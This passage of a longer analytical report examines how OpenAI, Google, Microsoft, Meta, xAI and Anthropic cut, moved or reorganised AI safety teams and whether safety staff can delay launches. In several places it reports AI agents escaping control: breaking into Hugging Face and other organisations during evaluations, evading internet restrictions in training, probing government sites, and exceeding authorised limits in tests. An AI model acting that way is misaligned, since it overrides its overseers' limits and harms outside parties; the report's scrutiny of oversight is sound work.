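Both sides accept most of the facts. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February, no longer leads Preparedness and now studies the implications of self-improving AI systems. Responsibility for the different risks is divided among senior staff by subject. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget had originally reported "staff cuts".

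They disagree about whether these people still form a team, and perhaps about whether the division by subject was new. OpenAI's position on the second point has some earlier support, because a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was already distributed across several teams, for areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. If so, the July 2026 change may have been as small as Engadget came to believe, but much of the central team that critics thought OpenAI had just abolished may have disappeared more than a year earlier, with far less publicity.

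Who took over from Scandinaro matters more. OpenAI's statement mentions three groups of specialists and Jain, but no new head of Preparedness between them. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that someone still held that job in July. If OpenAI has not filled the post, catastrophic risk has gone from being one manager's whole job to being part of Jain's, so it gets less attention from senior leadership whether or not the specialists still count as a team.

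By then the claim that OpenAI had disbanded the team had spread widely. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the claim as fact. The entry is dated 16 August, two days before OpenAI's denial reached most readers. The number of closed teams also varies between reports. TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, but left out Mission Alignment. Adnkronos also called Preparedness the third, although it had already listed three others, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

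David Robinson's departure in October 2026 may affect what OpenAI publishes, because he had helped to produce the company's system cards. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, but Heidecke and then Jain had headed safety systems, so he probably led only part of it. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that he left because of problems with OpenAI's culture and an unsafe approach to development, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* (2026). Outsiders can at least compare OpenAI's next system cards with the ones he worked on.

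The table applies the five checks to each case.

| Case | Posts | Compute | Reporting line | Mandate | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff, 2024 | About 14 of 30 people left; replacements unknown | Superalignment short of chips; others unknown | Some moved to other teams | Some continued similar work | "Chilling effect", according to Kokotajlo; amount unknown |
| AGI Readiness, Oct 2024 | Brundage left, others reassigned; later numbers unknown | Unknown | Economists to the chief economist, others dispersed | Some projects transferred; no known successor as adviser | Unknown |
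| Mission Alignment, Feb 2026 | Seven people reassigned; their new work unknown | Unknown | Dispersed | No known successor | Unknown |
| Merger with research, Jul 2026 | Heidecke left, Jain replaced him for the time being | Unknown | Safety teams now under Glaese | No reported change | Unknown |
| Preparedness, Jul–Aug 2026 | No known job losses; new head unknown | Unknown | Subject leaders under Jain | Divided by subject | Unknown |

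The evidence for a cut is strongest for the AGI safety staff of 2024, where many people left and the Superalignment team had also complained about a lack of compute. For AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, the most likely loss is their mandate. As far as outsiders can tell, the merger and the change to Preparedness were both reorganisations, except that Preparedness lacked a head. OpenAI could fill most of the gaps in this evidence by publishing how many people work mainly on safety and how much compute they use.

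### One safety team or many

The main argument for spreading safety staff through a company is that they can object early, when changes are easy to make, rather than late, when changes usually cause a delay. Engineers may also take less care if they think safety is another department's job.

But a researcher inside a product team may depend for promotion on the manager whose launch she wants to delay. She may also spend more and more of her time on ordinary product work, even if her title doesn't change. A separate team protects its members from some of this pressure. It also gives the company somewhere to do research that isn't yet needed for any product. Goldman notes that researchers working on AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or using racist language.

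OpenAI's recent incidents give some support to this argument. Kommersant reported that in September 2026 a company representative attributed them to models developing faster than expected and to a lack of measures for detecting misalignment. The Superalignment team had planned to work on detecting misalignment, although it might have failed even if OpenAI had kept the team open.

A separate team also makes neglect easier to see. People could estimate Superalignment's share of OpenAI's compute because it was a distinct group, and probably nobody could have done so if its members had been spread across product teams. A single head also helps, because the board and regulators know whom to question when something goes wrong. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out what the company had promised on safety, "if we had done it, or who was working on it".

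OpenAI's history also shows that a separate team guarantees little. In July 2024 the company moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time, and it hired Scandinaro almost a year after Candela stepped down. Having a single head does not make a company much more accountable if outsiders don't know who that person is. Preparedness also had a head when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, but it is unclear how involved the team was in running them.

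A company can combine the two arrangements by having safety researchers sit with the engineers while a separate head decides their pay, promotions and compute. OpenAI's description of specialists who all report to Jain could fit this model, but Jain reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, and OpenAI has not said whether she controls a budget.

There would be good evidence for spreading the staff out if records showed plans changing early because a safety researcher objected, and if the number of people working mainly on safety held steady or grew. The case for a separate team would be stronger if product managers often overruled the researchers beside them, or if those researchers gradually moved into other work. It would also be stronger if dangers went unnoticed because they involved two subjects. For example, an AI agent that escapes from a test and hacks another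 company is a problem for both cybersecurity specialists and the people who study loss of control.

The new structure faced its first test in early August 2026, days after the reported end of Preparedness, when OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. This counts in the company's favour, since somebody there could still hold back a valuable model. How much credit the reorganisation deserves depends on who made the decision, and as TNW points out, OpenAI has not said. If Jain's specialists warned about the model and the research executives above them acted on the warning, the merged structure worked at least once. If Altman or the board stepped in because the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed the company, the slowdown is no evidence that safety staff have more influence inside research than they had outside it.

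## Safety teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

There is less evidence about safety teams at other developers than about OpenAI's, but some of the cuts are clearer. Microsoft eliminated an ethics team that had already lost most of its members. Google moved its main responsibility team into the part of the company that deals with governments, and former xAI employees say that hardly anyone there was working on safety. The checks on staff positions, compute, reporting line, mandate and published output apply to these companies too, although outsiders can often make only two or three of them.

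### Google

Google had the first widely reported dispute of this kind. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, and in late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She left that December. Google said she had resigned, but she said the company had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Research executives then told staff that, before July, they would change how the company reviewed its scientists' work, according to The Star's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021). The promise suggests they accepted part of the complaint, which was about the freedom to publish.

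A less famous case is closer to what happened in 2026. A small team in Google's global affairs division, called Responsible Innovation, used to check internal projects against the company's AI principles. By January 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, four people familiar with the changes said in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. That April, Google said it had recently moved some responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, without naming them. Google had therefore already placed AI reviewers in global affairs and reorganised them at least once.

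In August 2026 Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, based on an internal email, that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs. Besides testing models for dangerous capabilities, the team studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, Drecksler's (2026) summary of Woo's article. Staff told their managers that after the move they would be less independent and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES also reported a concern that the team would become worse at identifying cybersecurity threats in new models.

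The worry about access is understandable because evaluators need early versions of a model and need to know what the engineers plan to add next. They probably learn about these plans partly by working near the engineers. Google could replace some of this informal access with formal rights, such as a guaranteed date for receiving each version.

The team was not independent inside DeepMind either, because it belonged to the laboratory that builds Gemini and wants to launch it. In global affairs, it belongs to an organisation that wants governments to think well of Google. Some distance from DeepMind might help the team say that a test result should delay a launch, but global affairs looks like a worse place for people who have to report such a result to regulators.

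Google explained that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Darth Sahara also reports that Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, gave assurances about compute and headcount. Before the move, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described her as co-chair of the council that reviews the laboratory's research and projects. Whether she keeps that seat may matter more than the assurances, because the council gives her a regular way to object to a project.

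Drecksler also reports that some members asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind and that Google refused. The refusals help Google keep its promise on headcount, but they also mean that some of the 90 are there against their wishes, and experienced evaluators can find other jobs. The number who remain after a year would be better evidence than the number who moved.

The transfer came during a wider upheaval. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, gave up its day-to-day management in August to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Current and former employees said in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that delayed models and the loss of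 prominent staff had already caused tension. Managers under such pressure have a reason to remove anything that slows a laboratory down, but there is no direct evidence that this is why Google moved the responsibility team.

Google also left some safety work where it was. Shane Legg, another DeepMind cofounder, leads its technical AGI safety teams, which research future systems. Two researchers in this area, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had resigned by mid-September. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) quotes their public explanations, which are about the danger of AI in general and the speed of its development. Engels said he had enjoyed the work at DeepMind, and he turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic before joining METR. These departures are not evidence that Google had deprived their team of resources.

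Several other people left over Google's agreements to let the US military use its models on classified networks. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, wrote that Google signed such a deal after senior managers had insisted it would not, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google has said that its agreements contain conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes campaigning against such a deal because he wanted the company's ethics commitments "to hold under pressure". If Turner's account is right, Google's safety staff had little authority over an important decision, which is a loss even if they kept their jobs and compute.

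### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team in two stages, Platformer reported in March 2023. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved to different jobs in the company. Microsoft eliminated the team in early 2023, during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

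The evidence about Microsoft's motive is unusually direct. Platformer had a recording of the October 2022 meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the reorganisation to the team. He said Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Companies that break up a safety team usually cite efficiency or closer cooperation, which leaves outsiders to guess how much the launch schedule mattered.

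Microsoft answered that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people did this work, just over a third of them full time. That is roughly 120 full-time staff, four times as many people as the Ethics and Society team had at its peak. Microsoft's account of its overall staffing may well have been true even though it eliminated that team.

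But the lost team helped product designers apply the rules that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. A former member told Platformer that people often read those rules and did not know what to do with them. Hiring more people to write rules would not solve this problem. In 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote a draft code of conduct intended to keep advanced models under human control, as Observer notes. Somebody would need to help designers apply that code too before it affected a product.

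Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, The Information reported in November 2023. Most members were joining the group that built generative AI products, and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it still prioritized safe and responsible AI and that the members would continue to support that work across the company. Business Insider had already reported layoffs on the team earlier that year.

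After the break-up, everyone reported to someone new, usually someone with a product to ship. The change may also have put their knowledge where it was useful, since Meta was adding generative AI to its apps at the time. Determining which effect was stronger would require knowing how many of the transferred staff still spent most of their time on responsible AI a year later.

Meta's later changes affected its risk assessments, in which reviewers look for privacy problems and other possible harms before an app changes. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues, but the documents suggested that it was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October Meta laid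 off staff in its risk organisation and told employees that automated checks had reduced the need for manual review.

Many of the people who lost their jobs in these layoffs worked on privacy and legal compliance in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so counting them with the Responsible AI team would exaggerate how many people Meta had removed from work on the safety of AI models. The layoffs could still affect AI safety if the remaining reviewers also assess new AI features, because an automated check is likely to miss a danger that nobody thought to include in the questionnaire.

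### xAI

The accusation against xAI is that it never took safety work seriously. In February 2026 two former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One called safety "a dead org", and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the chatbot Grok or its image model. According to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*, the second also said that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a form of censorship.

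They spoke while many senior people were leaving xAI. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two cofounders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. One was Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety and thanked Musk in his farewell post. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes Musk as saying that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". He also wrote on X that safety was everyone's job, and dismissed the idea of a powerless department that existed to reassure outsiders.

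Musk has a point about powerless departments, as the complaints from OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest. But if safety is everyone's job, it should be visible in the product, and Grok's record is poor. It had recently produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Both former employees were also disappointed that xAI was merely catching up with its rivals.

A third former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, has made a similar complaint under his own name. He sued xAI in June 2026, claiming that he had repeatedly told his supervisors it was failing to prioritise safety in Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). According to his lawsuit, Kim was worried that Grok might encourage discrimination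 and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026).

Kim's account is probably independent of the two in The Verge, because he left xAI months before the first source, who was still there in 2026, and the second had left only recently. It is still an allegation by someone with a financial interest in winning, and he filed the suit days before the stock-market listing of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, when bad publicity could do the most harm. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs a think tank on AI safety, which gives him both expertise and a cause to promote. According to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026), a former xAI engineer, evidently Kim, repeated the accusations at a New York City Council hearing in October, which made the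 claims better known but did not add another witness.

Parts of Kim's complaint contradict the claim of "zero safety", at least for 2025. After Grok compared itself to Hitler that July, he worked on a new evaluation of Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. xAI also published a risk management framework and a report on the testing of Grok 4 that August. The company most likely did a small amount of safety work in 2025 and lost some of the people doing it by early 2026. The number of people who did this work and the amount of compute they used are unknown.

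### Anthropic

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic partly out of concern about safety, and it has a better reputation for safety than the other developers. Complaints about it have mostly concerned its policies and culture. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, writing in an open letter that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The same month, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, weakening its promise to pause development. Jacob Coxon, another researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Sharma came closest to describing a loss of priority, but he did not say that the company had refused him staff or chips.

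The commentator thezvi finds Anthropic's technical staff noticeably more thoughtful about safety than people at other developers. Lately, though, he has also met employees who expect to "muddle through" because they think they are better at operations than their competitors. His impressions of Anthropic's culture come from conversations with people he happened to meet, and they cannot show whether safety work there is growing or shrinking.

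In August 2026 Anthropic announced a change in the opposite direction, saying that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. That is more people than Google's entire responsibility team. The move also costs Anthropic the revenue from features those engineers would otherwise have built.

Whether they count as safety staff depends on what they now do. Security engineers who stop an AI agent from escaping a test or prevent thieves from stealing a model should count. Others protect office accounts and customer payments, as they would at any software company. Reliability work usually means keeping a service running, which does not make the model less dangerous. Privacy work does reduce harm, but most of it has little to do with the catastrophic risks that Anthropic emphasises.

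Suppose that a developer has 100 people working mainly on safety and moves 150 engineers into these three areas, 50 into each. If it counts all of them, its safety staff has grown from 100 to 250. If it counts only the security engineers who work on containing models or protecting them from theft, and they are half of the 50, the total is 125. In either case, alignment research may not have increased. The numbers are invented because Anthropic did not say in its statement how the engineers are divided among the tasks or how long they will stay.

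The transfer deserves the same scrutiny as a transfer out of safety. An engineer who spends three months fixing security problems and then returns to product work has helped, but has not added a lasting position. The change still matters even though these people are not alignment researchers. Engineers can build the barriers and monitoring that alignment researchers recommend, and a company may need many more engineers than people to write papers.

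### Which cases were cuts

| Case | Posts | Compute | Reporting line | Mandate | Published output | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google responsibility team, 2026 | About 90 people moved; assurance on headcount | Assurance from Google | DeepMind to global affairs | No announced change | Too early to judge | Move |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | About 30, then 7, then none; most transferred | Not in dispute | Team eliminated | Help for product designers lost its own team | Company rules continued | Cut |
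| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | Earlier layoffs, then transfers | Not in dispute | Mostly to product managers | Members to continue in other teams | Unclear | Break-up after a cut |
| Meta risk review, 2025 | Layoffs | Not in dispute | Unclear | Automation of routine reviews | Reviews are internal | Cut, partly outside AI safety |
| xAI, 2025–26 | Several departures; totals unknown | Unknown | No separate safety group, reportedly | "Everyone's job", according to Musk | Framework and test report in 2025 | Probable cut |
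| Anthropic transfer, 2026 | About 150 engineers gained | Not part of the announcement | Unclear | Security, reliability and privacy | Too early to judge | Gain for security; safety share unclear |

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company cutting a safety team, because figures for the team's size before and after are available and the company did not deny eliminating it. Google is the clearest case of a company moving one. It helps to distinguish layoffs from transfers because a company can do both within a year, as Meta did, and critics may describe them as one event.

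Some of these cases look better supported than they are because many articles repeat earlier reports. Articles about Google's responsibility team appeared in several languages, but much of the coverage, including Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, repeats Woo's report. The move itself is still well supported, because Woo had seen the email and Google defended the decision. The evidence for the staff's fears is weaker, since readers cannot tell how many people shared them. Similarly, The Decoder and Futurism add no new witnesses to the two in The Verge's report.

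OpenAI appears in far more reports than these companies do, partly because it has had more named teams to close. A developer that closes three of its ten safety teams will get three bad news stories and still have seven teams, while one that closes its only team will get one story and have none left. A developer that never creates a safety team has none to disband, so it may escape this kind of criticism altogether.

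OpenAI's outspoken former employees also increase the number of stories about the company, because each one can make the next story easier to write by giving reporters new information and introducing them to former colleagues. One of them, Miles Brundage, commented on David Robinson's resignation that the problem was "not just an OpenAI issue", in a post that thezvi reproduces. Brundage has far more inside knowledge of OpenAI than of its rivals, but the cases at Microsoft and Meta support his claim.

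Some of the difference may still be real. The disputes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not involve a promise as definite as OpenAI's 20% compute pledge. A fair comparison of developers would require the number of safety staff at each company and the rate at which they leave.

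## Testing time and the power to delay a launch

A safety team's test results may arrive after managers have fixed the launch date, or go to executives who have no duty to act on them, and figures for staff and compute don't show either problem.

A short testing window does the most harm when a model fails. Suppose a team has seven days and needs four to test a model and analyse the results. If the model passes, the team finishes early. If it fails, engineers might spend three days on a fix, and the team would need another four to test the new version, or eleven in all. The team would then have to ask for a delay, as it would with any window that leaves no time for a second round of tests.

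### From finished model to release

OpenAI has published enough about its procedure to show roughly where safety staff can stop a model.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Automated monitors look for dangerous behaviour | Safety, security and research staff |
| Move to internal use | Safety review | Reviewers, sometimes with the Safety Advisory Group |
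| Capability rating | Evaluators test for dangerous abilities | Nobody directly, but a high rating makes stronger safeguards compulsory |
| Launch decision | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | Company leaders, or the board's safety committee |
| Safety report | Staff describe the tests in a system card | Nobody, unless the company makes the report a condition of launch |

Safety staff have the most power at the first step, when a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But the alert itself can take up to 30 minutes, so a model could continue for about an hour. The rule also covers a particular experiment or training run rather than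 a product launch.

Later in the process, the decision passes to more senior people who have other responsibilities. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions at each stage, which does not guarantee a review. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It is unclear how often the committee has used this power, and it presumably gets most of its information about a model from the executives it oversees.

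### Squeezed tests and late reports

Testers had plenty of time with GPT-4, about six months before its release in March 2023, the Financial Times later reported. But OpenAI seems to have bypassed its own approval procedure for some uses of the model. A Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft had to approve such uses in advance. According to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

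Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. It also lists a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols among the matters on which directors thought Altman had not been open with them before they fired him in 2023. OpenAI has said that a law firm's review found that the directors did not fire him over product safety. That finding concerns why he briefly lost his job and does not establish that the features had approval. If Hagey's account is right, six months of testing did not guarantee the testers' colleagues a say in what the company released.

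OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model had passed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests, and that a further analysis they completed after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

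OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its safety report, published almost three months after the launch, rated persuasion a medium risk, which the company's rules allowed. The rushed tests may therefore have given the right result, but the people who ran them had little chance to check it before the launch. Within a week of the launch, Altman and Brockman wrote of the company's safety standard for future models that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

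In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers often had only days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made the work faster. This is a good answer for fixed sets of questions, which computers can run by the thousand overnight, but it is less convincing for testing by experts, who learn by trial and error how someone could misuse a model. The Financial Times also reported complaints that the company had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were practically identical, but outsiders would need both to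 check this.

Google's dispute was about documentation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Google said that it had tested the model beforehand and that the first release was only experimental, but within days it opened that release to people with free accounts. If Google's account is accurate, the delay took no time away from testing, though the public used the model for three weeks without a report on its risks. A late report is weak evidence of late testing, but it does show that the company was willing to launch before publishing one.

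### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, so he repeatedly saw how testing and documentation fitted around a launch. He also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, according to The Indian Express.

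Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He thinks this worked well for chatbots, he told NPR in an interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). But he objects that trial and error is bound to produce errors, and their consequences grow with the models' abilities, according to NDTV Profit's summary of his essay. At some point an error could be so serious that nobody gets to correct it, and the method would then fail completely, however quickly the company repairs ordinary mistakes.

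The Israeli newspaper Globes describes Robinson's examples. OpenAI improved its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Later, a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had intended it to. Robinson also said that Anthropic had accidentally disabled some of its own protections through incorrect settings. He blames such failures on a fast and improvised way of working rather than on unusual negligence at one company. The second OpenAI example supports him best because it happened after the company had tightened its controls in response to the first.

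His resignation started an argument about iterative deployment among current and former OpenAI staff, which thezvi reproduces. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon called the method "a massive success" and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through deployment. Miles Brundage, who had helped to popularise the term, replied that companies also use it to justify shipping products with flaws they already know about, which speeds up the launch but teaches them nothing. When a product causes harm, outsiders can apply Brundage's distinction by checking whether staff had found the problem before launch. The system card sometimes includes this information.

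Robinson wants AI developers to work more like airports and nuclear power stations. In the NPR interview he described a tired aircraft mechanic who checks the wrong box. An airline plans for such mistakes, so another safeguard catches the error before it causes a crash. This planning is slow, careful work that requires expertise. As far as Robinson knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. If so, OpenAI could have employed many safety researchers and still lacked an important kind of safety expert.

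OpenAI had accepted much of this in principle a few days before the essay appeared. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complications that are hard to predict. That difficulty is real, since aircraft engineers understand their machines far better than anyone understands a large model. It can also be a reason to train such models more slowly, and Robinson and the company seem to disagree on this point.

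OpenAI replied to him that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company pointed to its work with outside evaluators and to better monitoring during training. These measures are relevant but do not address his points about missing expertise or the pace of ordinary launches. A company could stop for emergencies and still rush from one launch to the next.

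On *The Ezra Klein Show*, Robinson called alignment a "science problem" and said the difficulty was not a lack of resources or effort but that "we don't know how." If he is right, OpenAI could give alignment researchers all the chips they asked for and still be unable to make a much more capable model safe. Researchers could still need more compute than they have, because new science about models comes largely from experiments on models, and Leike's team said in 2024 that it was struggling to get the compute for them.

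The missing science also strengthens Robinson's case for delay. A company can't reliably buy a discovery by a certain date, but it can wait for the discovery before building the systems that depend on it. Robinson explicitly asks for the science to come before models significantly more capable than today's.

Robinson is a better witness on launches than on alignment research. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* says he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team translated between the models' builders and the public. He would have known when test results arrived and how hard it was to finish a report on time, but he probably knew less about whether researchers were short of chips. Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called him sober and thoughtful and agreed that AI developers have adopted too little from professional safety engineering.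 The accounts in The Indian Express and NDTV Profit mention no launch that Robinson tried to stop, so his resignation is evidence of haste rather than of a particular warning that executives overruled.

### The holds of 2026

OpenAI's claim that it slows down when necessary has some support from the previous few months. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each task before allowing it to resume. According to Help Net Security, the new security rules caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. The rules also delayed safety researchers, who need to run the same models, and OpenAI said it was giving priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments.

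On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its caution to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest danger level in the *Preparedness Framework*.

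The second reason matters because the rule existed before the crisis. The framework requires strong safeguards for a model at the Critical level while the company is still developing it. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the pause as keeping a commitment to intervene when capabilities get ahead of safety. Robinson had led the drafting of the framework's current version, which may have helped slow the company down shortly before he left.

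The delay was fairly short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, it began to release the model with restrictions on its hacking abilities. This was less than four weeks after it first concluded that Astra might be Critical. That may have been enough time to build good safeguards, but a company in a hurry would also have wanted to end the hold about then.

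OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so after the model in training had evaded its internet restrictions, and that this time it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the company acted after its models had escaped its control.

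GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a product. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A test result seems to have been enough to stop the release, without anyone outside the company being harmed first. But the decision came within days of the September pause, when another failure would have been unusually embarrassing.

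Anthropic's hold resembled OpenAI's first one. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. At the end of August it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic lost some testing as well as some training, so such a halt can temporarily leave a safety team with less information about the models.

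| Hold | Trigger | Relevant rule already in place | Better explained as |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on code and internet tools, Jul–Aug | Hugging Face attack | None known | Response to an incident |
| OpenAI's training pauses, Aug | The attack and early evidence about Astra | Safeguards for Critical models | A mixture |
| OpenAI's wider pause, Sep | Models evading controls | 30-minute rule, for the affected activity only | Response to incidents |
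| GPT-6.1 Astra, Sep | Internal tests | Safety review before release | Possibly standing authority |
| Anthropic's halts, Aug | Break-ins during evaluations | Unclear | Response to incidents |

Most of these holds look like responses to incidents. The companies deserve credit for them, because they could have carried on, but the holds do not show that a safety team could have stopped a launch without an incident. A safety team has standing authority if it can delay a model because of a test result, under a rule written beforehand, even when no journalist or prosecutor is watching. The clearest sign would be a record of a safety lead getting a delay that the people responsible for the product opposed. Unexplained exceptions would count against such authority, as would a hold that ended at a convenient time for the launch, before the company had met its own conditions.

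It would also help to know what a pause cost the developer. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Astra was so popular in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When chips are that scarce, suspending a training run frees capacity for customers, so a pause can be cheaper than it looks. Siddiqui also cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Coordination would make a long pause easier to sustain, but if OpenAI will slow down only when its rivals do, its safety staff cannot order a pause on their own.

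The assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November may give outsiders some of the missing evidence. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and that another evaluator, Apollo Research, will see records of behaviour that monitors flagged and of the interventions that followed. Those records could show how often and how quickly staff stop a model during training. To learn whether anyone can stop a launch, the assessors would also need to see the recommendations that OpenAI's leaders rejected.

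## Measuring the compute and staff that go to safety

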